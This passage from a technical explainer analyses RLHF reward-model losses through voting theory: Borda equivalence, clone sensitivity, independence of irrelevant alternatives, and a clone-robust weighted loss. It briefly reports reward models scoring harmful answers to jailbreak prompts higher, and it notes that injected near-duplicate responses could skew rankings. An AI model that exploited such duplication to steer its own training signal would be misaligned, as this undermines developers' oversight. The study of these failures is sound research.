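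The penalty on large scores doesn't change the order, although the predicted and observed win rates no longer match exactly. It adds λ*r*(*x*) to the slope and therefore λ*t* to *f*, which still rises with *t*. Procaccia and colleagues use this penalised form of the identity and prove a weighted version of it for their own loss.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three alternatives. In terms of rankings, their population looks like this:

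- 60% of annotators rank A, then B, then C.
- 30% rank B, then C, then A.
- 10% rank C, then B, then A.

A is the first choice of most annotators and beats each rival head to head. But its win rates of 60% and 60% average 60%, while B's 40% and 90% average 65%. The unpenalised fit gives scores of about 1.17 to B, 1.03 to A and 0 to C, with these predictions:

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
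|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

The fit is off by nearly 14 percentage points on every pair, and it reverses the order of the first pair. Yet each alternative's average is exactly right, because A's shortfall against B cancels its surplus against C, and the same happens for B and C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the result can be read in terms of percentiles. For a single annotator, an alternative's win rate is roughly its percentile, the share of the set that the annotator ranks below it. The Borda score averages these percentiles over the annotators, so it does not reflect how strongly anyone feels. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about grants for poorer students. A few users need the grants badly, but the fitted scores are still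 higher for responses that leave the information out.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes that every pair is compared equally often, or at least that every alternative faces opponents from the same distribution. Otherwise Zermelo's property still holds for the number of wins, but that number no longer determines the ranking. A chess player who meets only beginners can win nearly every game and still deserve a modest rating. In the version Halpern and colleagues prove, a language model can supply the opponents, and each opponent is weighted by how often it appears.

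The proof also assumes known win rates. With a finite sample, the scores follow the sample's win rates, including sampling errors. Finally, the proof needs the loss to have a minimum, where its slope is zero, which is one reason to include the penalty.

The assumption that most obviously fails in practice is that every alternative has its own free score. A reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, which can break even unanimity, the requirement that *x* score higher than *y* if every annotator prefers *x* to *y*. Free scores satisfy unanimity because anyone who prefers *y* to some third alternative must also prefer *x* to it, so *x* has the higher average win rate. But Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that a reward that is linear in fixed features can put *y* above *x* even when every annotator prefers *x*. Minimising the loss fits one set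 of parameters to all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may rank the unanimous pair wrongly.

So the Borda result describes an ideal case, and how closely a given network approaches it has to be measured. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with artificial data in which the alternatives were numbers *a* between 0 and 1. Every annotator valued an alternative below 0.8 at *a*. Above 0.8, half of them valued it at 2*a* and the other half at 0. The average value is *a* throughout, so it rises steadily, but the average win rate climbs to 0.9 just below the threshold, drops to 0.45 just above it, and recovers only to 0.55 at *a* = 1. The fitted scores closely followed the win rate.

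They also trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training. The figure was 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on both. This shows that the loss blends incompatible judgements, but almost any averaging rule would also give an intermediate result, so it isn't much evidence for Borda in particular.

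### Majority-vote labels

Developers often have several annotators judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. Each *p*(*x* ≻ *y*) becomes 1 or 0, so an alternative's average win rate becomes the share of opponents it beats by majority. The Copeland rule ranks alternatives by that share. In the example above, A now comes first with two victories, followed by B with one and C with none.

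Copeland isn't independent of clones either, as the 48-voter election showed, but the problem is narrower. If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, Copeland reproduces it however many clones are added. The problem arises when they form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that all three tie with one victory each. If B gains an evenly matched clone, A wins with two victories, while B and its clone have one and a half each and C still has one.

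Reducing the labels to a majority also loses information, since a response that 51% of annotators prefer gets the same label as one that 99% prefer. If each pair has only one annotator, the reduction has no effect, because the majority of one label is that label.

Pairwise comparisons are enough to compute some voting rules besides Borda, but not all. Suppose two annotators rank three alternatives B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair is split evenly, and it would also be split evenly if they ranked them A, B, C and C, B, A, but then A would have a first place and B would have none. A developer therefore can't determine the plurality winner from pairwise win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, of all the rules that award points by position, only Borda and its rescalings can be computed from win rates alone. Among clone-resistant rules, instant-runoff can't be computed this way because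 it also needs first places, but ranked pairs can because it needs only the pairwise margins.

### When duplicates do no harm

Although the loss ranks like Borda, duplicates can be a problem for a reward model only when no single set of scores can account for all the win rates.

Suppose there are true scores *s* such that the population's win rate for every pair is σ(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)). Setting *r* equal to *s* then makes every bracket in the derivative zero, so it doesn't matter how many brackets there are or how often each pair occurs. The unpenalised fit therefore recovers *s*, up to an additive constant, from any mix of alternatives.

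For example, let A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A beat C 90% of the time. Scores spaced ln 3 apart fit these rates exactly. Now add nine exact copies of A. A's average win rate falls from 82.5% to about 56%, because most of its opponents are now copies of itself, and B's falls from 50% to about 30%. The fitted scores don't change, because the model accounts for the strength of the new opponents.

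With the penalty, the scores change a little. In the earlier example with a 75% win rate and λ = 0.1, adding a copy of *x* raises the gap from 0.88 to about 0.94, because the extra comparisons reduce the penalty's relative weight. The order stays the same.

No single set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all the win rates in the 60/30/10 population. Under the model, the odds along a chain multiply. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1 and B's against C are 9 to 1, so A should beat C at odds of 13.5 to 1, or about 93% of the time, but A wins only 60%. The fitted scores therefore can't match every win rate, and how far they miss each one depends on how many times each opponent appears.

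Each extra copy of an alternative *z* adds *p*(*x* ≻ *z*) to *x*'s total and *p*(*y* ≻ *z*) to *y*'s. If *x* is ahead, copies of *z* can put *y* in front only if *y* does better against *z* than *x* does. This never happens when all the win rates come from one set of scores, because the alternative with the higher score does better against every alternative. In the 60/30/10 population, each copy of C adds 0.9 to B's total but only 0.6 to A's, so copies of C can put B ahead of A.

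Disagreement between annotators does not by itself cause harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if each annotator's deviations from the average are independent across alternatives and follow the same distribution. The alternative with higher average utility then does better against every opponent, so duplicates can't reverse the order in this case either. But independence is a strong assumption, because someone who dislikes long answers will dislike all of them, and someone who objects to a political view will object to it in every wording.

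Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably estimate a population's average scores from pairwise comparisons. With one annotator, the Bradley–Terry fit converges to that annotator's true scores as comparisons accumulate, but with two annotators and two alternatives, any algorithm's estimate can be arbitrarily far from their average, even if the algorithm has the exact win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with annotators who always choose the option they value more. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the annotators value B at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3. The comparisons split evenly in both, but the average value of B is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

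When annotators differ, the developer has to choose an aggregation rule, and using the standard loss means using the Borda count by default. Procaccia and colleagues later constructed a population with three types of annotators in which adding a near-copy of an alternative changes which alternative scores highest.

### Red buses, blue buses and felines

Economists already knew of a related problem with the logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. It gives each option in a set a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, so the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on their own scores. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns how a group ranks two candidates rather than how often people choose each option.

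The standard counterexample is the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half the buses blue. Presumably the drivers keep driving and the passengers divide between the colours, so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. But the logit model keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers at one to one, and gives the blue bus the same share as the red one because they are equally good. It therefore predicts a third for each option, which reduces the share of commuters who drive from a half to a third.

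Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, found the same fault in RLHF. In their version, a language model guesses a person's favourite pet, and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, adding "feline" shouldn't change the share for "dog", but the logit model cuts it from a half to a third.

To see what this does to a reward model, they imagine a population with two types of people. Type 1 is 60% of the population and likes only messages in one category, say conservative commentary. Type 2 is the other 40% and likes only messages in the other, say liberal commentary. Each person is indifferent between messages they like and picks one at random.

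If everyone chooses among two conservative messages and one liberal message, the conservatives split their choices, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The logit model matches these shares exactly by giving the liberal message a score ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each of the others. Training a language model on this reward pushes it towards the commentary that most people don't want. If the same people see one message of each kind, the conservative message gets 60% of the choices and scores ln(3/2), or about 0.41, higher than the liberal one.

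This is vote-splitting, as in Tideman's school election. The extra conservative message hurts its own side, whereas extra clones tend to help under Borda. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether annotators pick one favourite from a list or compare pairs.

When this population compares only pairs, messages in the same category split 50–50 and messages in different categories split 60–40. Two scores with a gap of ln(3/2) fit every pair exactly, so a single shared model describes the pairwise data even though the two types disagree completely. Xu and colleagues accordingly find that the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs and then optimising against it gives the right answer here.

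They also work out when longer lists fail. Suppose a language model fills each list with *k* messages, and each message has probability ζ of belonging to the majority's category. Among lists that contain both kinds, the average share of majority-type messages is

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

If this share, *F*, is greater than the share of people who want such messages, the reward model gives those messages the lower score. For pairs, *F* is always ½, so the majority's category wins as it should. In their simulations, ζ is 0.8 and the majority is 60%. *F* is then exactly at the 0.6 threshold for lists of three and above it, at about 0.66, for lists of four. Perversely, the error is more likely when the starting model already produces a lot of what people want.

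They prove that the trained language model's probability of producing the minority's category approaches 1. This is a bit stronger than it should be, because in their set-up the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty grows with the dataset. With a fixed penalty, a score gap of 0.29 would shift the probabilities in the same wrong direction, but not to an extreme.

Xu and colleagues then tested this on real text. They sampled answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 tended to add detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, preferring concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70%. It chose one of its own answers in about 70% of queries, regardless of how many answers were listed.

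Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 800 queries with one answer each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and another on 800 queries with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The model trained on pairs picked the annotator's choice in around 70% of test pairs. The model trained on lists of four did so in less than half, because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This is expected, since the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The experiment covers one prompt with simulated annotators, but the effect is large and they report similar results for other prompts.

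They suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise results, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The simplest conversion, in which the chosen message beats each of the others, doesn't help in their example. A given conservative message beats the liberal one in 30% of queries and loses to it in 40%, so the liberal message still wrongly scores ln(4/3) higher. Full rankings, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, avoid the problem because a conservative would rank *both* conservative messages above the liberal one.

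Methods that use pairs aren't always robust to clones either. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of people's preferences, trains the language model directly and uses the log of each message's probability as its score. If 60% of people prefer any message in a group of 10 to any message in another group, each message in the first group should be 1.5 times as likely as each in the second. The first group then gets 60% of the total probability if the second also has 10 messages, but only 13% if the second has 100. Xu and colleagues infer that such methods will favour long answers, because there are many more ways to word an idea that takes a thousand words than one that takes ten.

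### The request for clone independence

In December 2023, the month both of these papers appeared, a workshop on social choice and AI ethics met in Berkeley. It led to a position paper by twelve researchers from voting theory, philosophy and machine learning. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call fitting one reward model to diverse annotators a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule deliberately.

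They illustrate the choice with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda puts C first with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff eliminates C and elects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs elects B, because the majorities form a cycle and A's victory over B is the narrowest. Each alternative therefore wins under one of the three rules. A developer who minimises the standard loss picks C, as Borda does, probably without knowing that other rules would pick a different winner.

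Procaccia and colleagues credit this paper with identifying independence of clones as a desirable property for RLHF, on the grounds that a chatbot's responses may be very similar to one another, and with pointing out that Borda lacks it. In the 23-voter example, suppose B has a single duplicate that voters are equally likely to rank just above or just below it. On average, B gains 11.5 points from the new contest and C gains 10, so B overtakes C by 35.5 to 35, and the same switch would occur under the standard loss.

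## January 2025: a definition for near-duplicates, and proof that the standard loss fails it

Tideman's criterion can't be applied directly to a reward model. Annotators compare pairs instead of ranking all the responses, so nobody can check whether two responses are next to each other on every ballot. Their choices are also noisy, so even two identical responses will usually have slightly different win-loss records. In January 2025 Procaccia and colleagues therefore proposed new definitions of a clone and of what should stay the same when one is added. They published the work that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

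The reasons for wanting robustness to near-duplicates were partly practical. If a method is sensitive to them, a developer has to check each new batch of responses against all the old ones. Someone who can contribute responses could add copies to skew the result.

### Annotators, features and distances

The model starts with a reference space *S*, which contains every possible alternative as a point with *d* numerical features. The dataset covers only a finite set *M* of these points. Each annotator *i* has a private reward function *r<sub>i</sub>* and follows the Bradley–Terry model, choosing *x* over *y* with probability σ(*r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *r<sub>i</sub>*(*y*)). The population's win rate is the average over all *n* annotators:

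$$p^*(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_i(x) - r_i(y)\big)$$

An average of logistic functions generally isn't a logistic function of the average scores, so the population as a whole may not fit the Bradley–Terry model even if every annotator fits it perfectly.

The assumption from the background section, that an annotator's rewards for nearby alternatives are close, takes this form with a fixed rate *K*:

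$$|r_i(x) - r_i(x')| \le K\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

This is a Lipschitz condition. The logistic function's slope is never more than ¼, so if *x* and *x*′ are a distance ε apart, their win rates against any third alternative differ by at most *K*ε/4. With *K* = 2 and a distance of 0.1, the difference is at most five percentage points. Each must also win between 45% and 55% of the time against the other.

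Procaccia and colleagues apply the definition only to representative datasets, in which the observed win rate for every pair equals the population's. Suppose annotators have compared a response with its rivals ten times, and a near-copy is then added with a thousand comparisons. Those comparisons are also evidence about the original, so a sensible method should change the original's score. The restriction excludes the effects of sampling error, leaving only changes that would remain with unlimited data.

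### Robustness to approximate clones

A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every finite set *M* and every δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Take any new alternative *x*′ within ε of some *x* in *M*. Let *r* be the scores that the method fits to a representative dataset on *M*, and *r*′ the scores it fits after *x*′ joins. Then

$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in M$$

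In words, the copy must score about the same as the original, and every old score must stay about where it was.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. A method that gave every newcomer a score of zero would leave the old scores alone, but it would make a reworded version of an excellent answer look mediocre. The standard loss fails because adding a copy changes the scores of other alternatives. It does give the copy almost the same score as the original, because the two have almost the same win rates and the fitted score depends continuously on them.

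### What changes from Tideman's criterion

Zavist and Tideman pictured clones as candidates at the same point in a space of attributes, but only as motivation. Their formal definition depended on the ballots. The January 2025 definition uses the space itself, so the developer has to supply both the space and the distance, which a voting theorist never needed to do.

Tideman's definition of a clone differs from the new one. Two responses that every annotator ranks next to each other are clones under Tideman's definition, even if they are far apart in feature space and so aren't approximate clones. His definition also covers decoys, such as B′, the candidate every voter ranked just below B, who let B overtake A under the Borda count. B′ isn't an approximate clone of B, because annotators must be nearly indifferent between approximate clones and every voter preferred B. Robustness under the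 new definition therefore doesn't protect against a faction that adds plainly worse versions of its favourite.

In return, this criterion covers every alternative's score, while Tideman's covers only which alternative wins. Reinforcement learning uses all of the scores.

Stable scores also protect the winner in most cases. If one alternative leads, a developer can choose δ much smaller than the lead, so that a close enough copy of a rival can't overturn it. The exception is an exact tie, which even a tiny change in scores can break. Small changes matter more in Delemazure's setting, where the counterexamples rely on a few votes deciding who survives a round, whereas a score can change slightly without affecting anything else.

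### Why merging duplicates isn't enough

Under this definition, adding an exact duplicate can't change the scores at all. A copy at distance zero is within every permitted ε, so the scores must change by less than every positive δ. Procaccia and colleagues call this property exact independence of clones and describe it as a very weak guarantee.

The standard loss is not robust even to exact duplicates, but this is easy to fix by grouping alternatives with identical features and pooling their comparisons before fitting. In a representative dataset, a group's pooled win rates equal those of the original alternative, so the model is fitted to the same alternatives and win rates as before the duplicates were added. It therefore gives the same scores, and each duplicate takes the score of its group.

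Merging exact copies doesn't help much with language models, which rarely produce the same long answer twice. If a copy replaces one adjective with a synonym, its features change slightly and it isn't merged. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) call criteria for exact clones "very brittle" because they guarantee nothing once a copy contains a little noise.

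Procaccia and colleagues rule out the natural next step, merging all responses within some small distance τ of each other, because the definition has to hold for every δ. Suppose *x* and *z* lie within τ of each other, and *x* beats *y* 80% of the time while *z* beats *y* 60% of the time. Merging them gives a pooled win rate of 70%. Adding a copy of *x* raises that rate to about 73%, because *x* now counts twice and *z* only once. Moving the copy closer to *x* doesn't reduce this jump.

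A smaller τ makes the worst jump smaller, since *x* and *z* must then be more alike. But the developer fixes τ in advance, while the definition allows any δ to be chosen afterwards, including one smaller than the jump. Keeping one representative from each group instead of pooling moves the problem to the edge of the threshold, where a tiny difference in position decides whether a response counts as a duplicate. A developer who only needs scores stable to within, say, 0.1 might still find merging good enough, and it would be easy to try first.

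### One distance for every dataset, or one for each

In the 2025 definition, ε is chosen after the set *M*, so the permitted distance may depend on the alternatives already in the dataset. A tolerance that works for ten well-separated answers may be too large for ten crowded ones.

The same three researchers later worded the definition differently in a survey with three others. In that survey, Halpern and colleagues require that for every δ there is an ε that works for *any* finite set of candidates. The two wordings differ in the same way as continuity and uniform continuity. Under the survey's wording, a developer could fix a safe distance once, whereas under the 2025 wording that distance may shrink as the dataset grows.

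The definition covers adding one copy at a time. Each addition changes the set, so the next copy may have to be closer to its original, and the permitted changes in score add up. Exact copies avoid this problem because a distance of zero is always permitted.

The 2025 proof that the weighted loss is robust supports the weaker wording. It takes ε = *c*δ², where the constant *c* depends on *M*, so halving the permitted change in scores means the copy must be four times closer. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem under the stronger wording and credit the 2025 paper, but that proof doesn't establish it. (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, who study how to weight the tasks in a benchmark, also use the stronger wording when they require that near-copies receive similar weights.)

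### The three-type population

To show that the standard loss isn't robust, Procaccia and colleagues need only one population in which a copy changes the scores. Theirs has three types of annotator, who value three alternatives as follows:

| | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| *b* | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| *c* | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

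The logarithms keep the arithmetic easy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that an annotator prefers one alternative to another are the ratio of the numbers inside the logarithms. Type 1 prefers *a* to *b* at odds of 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11. Type 2 does the same, and type 3 prefers *b* at odds of 100 to 1. Across the population,

$$p^*(a \succ b) = 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{10}{11} + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac{10}{11} + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{101} \approx 0.64$$

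For *b* against *c*, types 1 and 3 favour *b* at 10 to 1 and type 2 favours *c* at 100 to 1, which again gives 0.64. For *c* against *a*, types 2 and 3 favour *c* and type 1 strongly favours *a*, which gives 0.55. So a majority prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, which is a majority cycle like the one with three voters, but with noisy annotators and a slightly uneven split.

The standard loss ranks by total win rate, counting ½ for each alternative's imaginary contest with itself. The last two columns show the effect of adding *c*′, an exact duplicate of *c*:

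| | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Total | Against *c*′ | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 2.04 |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 2.14 |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.91 |

*a* leads before the duplication and *b* leads afterwards, although no annotator has changed their mind and every old win rate is the same.

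The whole change comes from the column for *c*′, which repeats the column for *c*. In that column *b* scores 0.19 more than *a*, which exceeds *a*'s original lead of 0.09, so *b* finishes about 0.10 ahead. In a cycle each alternative loses to a different rival, so which rival benefits depends on which alternative is copied. For example, each copy of *a* adds 0.55 to *c*'s total but only 0.50 to *a*'s own, and after four copies *c* leads *a* by 3.61 to 3.59. Any of the three alternatives can therefore finish first, depending on how many times the others appear.

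This is enough to prove the theorem. If *a* scores higher than *b* before the duplication and lower afterwards, at least one of their scores must have moved by some positive amount. For any δ below that amount, no ε can satisfy the definition, because *c*′ is at distance zero from *c* and therefore within every ε.

The size of the movement depends on the penalty. With λ = 0.1 and free scores, the fit changes like this:

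| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *c*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 | |
| After | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

These numbers are small, but optimisation can enlarge them. Suppose *a* and *b* start out equally likely, and a developer trains a language model to the exact optimum with β = 10. Before the duplication, *a* becomes almost three times as likely as *b*, but afterwards *b* becomes about two and a half times as likely as *a*.

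Removing exact duplicates first wouldn't prevent the reversal. If *c*′ is a near-copy of *c* at distance ε, its win rates against *a* and *b* can each differ from *c*'s by up to *K*ε/4. Since *b*'s lead after an exact duplication is about 0.10, *b* still overtakes *a* whenever *K*ε is below 0.19. Replacing a word or two with synonyms would keep the copy well within that range if the embedding behaves as the model assumes. Procaccia and colleagues gave the simulated annotators in their experiment the same rotated pattern of tastes.

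### Failing the definition without changing the ranking

The definition is strict enough that the standard loss fails it even when all annotators agree. In the earlier example, where *x* beats *y* 75% of the time and λ = 0.1, the fitted scores are 0.44 for *x* and −0.44 for *y*. Adding an exact copy of *x* changes them to 0.31 for *x* and its copy and −0.63 for *y*. The penalty makes the scores add up to zero, so counting *x* twice lowers all of them.

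The slide is harmless, because only the differences between scores matter and *x* stays ahead of *y*. But the definition compares the scores themselves, and both have moved by more than 0.1. So failing the definition doesn't by itself mean that anything has gone wrong in practice. The failure in the three-type population is more serious because the ranking changes.

The theorem shows only that such a population exists, not how often real annotators resemble it. This example needs a majority cycle and a narrow lead, but a cycle isn't always necessary, since copies of C also favour B over A in the 60/30/10 population, which has no cycle.

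### Two populations with the same comparisons

In the three-type population, the mean reward is 2.53 for *a*, 2.30 for *b* and 2.07 for *c*. Without duplicates, the standard loss picks *a*, the alternative with the highest mean reward, but it no longer does so once *c* is duplicated. The impossibility result mentioned in the last section rules out treating the mean reward as the correct answer and requiring a method to find it regardless of which alternatives are copied.

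Procaccia and colleagues prove it with two alternatives and two equally common types of annotator. Everyone values *a* at 0. In the first population, everyone values *b* at ln 2. In the second, half value *b* at ln κ and the other half at

$$\ln \frac{\kappa + 4}{2\kappa - 1}$$

where κ is a large number. This odd-looking expression makes the win rates match. Here are the populations with κ = 1,000:

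| | *b*'s value to one half | *b*'s value to the other half | Mean value of *b* | Share choosing *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/3 |
| Second population | 6.91 | −0.69 | 3.11 | 1/3 |

In the second population, one half, the enthusiasts, chooses *b* 99.9% of the time, and the other half chooses it about 33% of the time. The average is two thirds, as in the first population. Raising κ to a million increases the mean value of *b* to about 6.6, but *b*'s win rate among the enthusiasts can barely rise because the logistic function is nearly flat at that end. Comparisons therefore barely reflect how much more the enthusiasts value *b*.

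A method that receives only comparisons gets the same data from both populations and must return the same scores. The best it can do is fit a gap halfway between the two true means. With κ = 1,000, that gap is 1.90, which differs from each mean by 1.21. The error grows with κ. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved that every method misses the exact mean for some population, and this result adds that the error has no upper limit.

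The error can grow without limit only if rewards can too. If *K* and the size of the reference space are fixed, an annotator's scores for two alternatives can differ only by a limited amount, so the error is also limited, though it doesn't disappear. Halpern and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for any model of noisy choice in which the probability of preferring an alternative isn't a linear function of the difference in reward.

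Procaccia and colleagues also collect some solutions, all of which require more information than anonymous comparisons provide. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types in the population and how common each is. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can also work, under suitable assumptions. The time an annotator takes to choose gives some information about how strongly they feel. They note that earlier positive results on separating mixed populations require enough alternatives, and two are too few.

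### What robustness leaves undecided

Robustness to approximate clones therefore requires stable scores, which may still be wrong. A method that gives every alternative a score of zero satisfies the definition but is useless. A robust method needs some other justification for its scores, and for the weighted loss that justification is a reweighted version of the average win rate.

A clone-robust method can stop a third party from changing the ranking of *a* and *b* by rewording *c*, but the mean-reward result means it can't learn from comparisons alone that the average annotator values *a* most. In the three-type population, it could rank *a*, *b* or *c* first and still satisfy the definition, as long as duplicating *c* doesn't change its scores.

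## 2025: the reweighted loss and why it resists near-duplicates

Under the standard loss, an answer in six wordings counts as six opponents. Procaccia and colleagues keep the loss but change how much each opponent counts, so that near-copies together have roughly the influence one would have alone. They call the method the weighted MLE (maximum likelihood estimate).

### Uniqueness weights

The weights depend on where the alternatives lie in the reference space *S*, and not on what annotators think of them. Each point of *S* goes to the nearest alternative in the dataset *M*, and an alternative's uniqueness weight is the share of *S* that it collects:

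$$w(y) = \frac{1}{|S|}\int_{S} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\,y \in N(s)\,]}{|N(s)|}\, ds$$

Here |*S*| is the volume of the reference space, which must be finite, and *N*(*s*) is the set of alternatives nearest to *s*. The indicator **1** equals 1 if *y* is in that set and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1. Dividing by |*N*(*s*)| splits ties evenly, but this matters only for exact duplicates, which tie at every point. Two different alternatives tie only along the border between their regions, which has no volume.

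Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a unit square and three alternatives at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The alternative at (1,0) gets the lower right quarter of the square, so its weight is 0.25. The other two split the rest equally along a diagonal, so each has a weight of 0.375.

They then add a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9, 1). The border between the two is the vertical line at 0.95, so (1,1) keeps only a strip 0.05 wide and 0.5 high, which has an area of 0.025. The copy collects 0.395. Repeating the calculation with the copy closer to the corner gives the other rows of this table:

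| Distance of the copy | (0,0) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Copy | (1,1) and copy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.025 | 0.395 | 0.420 |
| 0.01 | 0.371 | 0.249 | 0.0025 | 0.377 | 0.380 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |

At a distance of 0.1, the copy has 16 times the weight of the original, because it lies between the original and almost everything else. This ratio grows as the copy moves closer, until the two coincide and the tie rule suddenly gives each half of their joint weight. The joint weight is much more stable. It rises from 0.375 to 0.420 when the copy is 0.1 away, because the copy takes a little weight from the other two corners, but it returns smoothly to 0.375 as the distance shrinks.

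The method relies on the joint weight. Uneven individual weights do not harm the exact solution, but they cause a problem in the published proof.

### The loss, term by term

The weighted loss is

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{x,y \in M} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x \in M} w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

In the first sum, *p*(*x* ≻ *y*) is the win rate in the data and −ln σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) is the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty for a win by *x*. The new part is the product of the two weights. (Pairs that match an alternative with itself contribute only a constant.)

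Suppose six of ten responses are rewordings of one answer, the other four are distinct, and the five answers occupy equal parts of the reference space. Each distinct response then has weight 1/5, and the rewordings have an average weight of 1/30. A comparison between two distinct responses gets a factor of 1/25, while a comparison between two rewordings of average weight gets 1/900, which is 36 times smaller.

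The formula uses win rates, so each pair counts once no matter how many annotators judged it. Multiplying each individual comparison by the two weights instead gives the same fit only if every pair has the same number of comparisons.

Down-weighting effectively discards some data. A rough measure of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which comes to about 16 pairs for the 45 pairs in the ten-response example. The theory doesn't account for this reduction because it assumes exact win rates, but with few comparisons the weighted scores could be noticeably noisier.

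The second sum, the penalty on large scores, is also weighted. Otherwise, an alternative with a small weight would contribute almost nothing to the first sum but still incur the full penalty, so its score would shrink towards zero. In the square, the original's score would shrink far more than its copy's, only because the original had the narrow strip. Weighting the penalty prevents this, as the next calculation shows.

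### The weighted average win rate

The same derivation that connects the standard loss to the Borda count works here. Changing *r*(*x*) affects every pair that contains *x*, and the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_w}{\partial r(x)} = w(x)\Big(\lambda\, r(x) + \sum_{y \in M} w(y)\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(y)) - p(x \succ y)\big]\Big)$$

The term for *y* = *x* is zero, since both the predicted and the observed win rate of an alternative against itself are ½. At the minimum the slope is zero for every *x*. Dividing by *w*(*x*) and rearranging gives

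$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,p(x \succ y) \;=\; \lambda\, r(x) + \sum_{y} w(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)$$

The left side is the weighted average win rate of *x*, the chance that *x* beats an opponent drawn with probability equal to that opponent's uniqueness weight. The right side is the average that the fitted scores predict, plus a correction for the penalty.

The common factor *w*(*x*) cancels, so an alternative's weight determines how much it counts as an *opponent*. A low weight doesn't directly lower the alternative's own score, so a very good answer with many near-duplicates can still rank first.

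The right side is *F*(*r*(*x*)), where

$$F(t) = \lambda t + \sum_{y} w(y)\,\sigma\big(t - r(y)\big)$$

As with the standard loss, *F* is the same increasing function for every alternative, so the fitted scores rank the alternatives by weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove both the identity and this corollary.

Take the three-type population again, in which duplicating *c* made *b* overtake *a* under the standard loss. If *a*, *b* and *c* each hold a third of the reference space, an exact duplicate *c*′ takes half of *c*'s share:

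| | Against *a* (weight 1/3) | Against *b* (1/3) | Against *c* (1/6) | Against *c*′ (1/6) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

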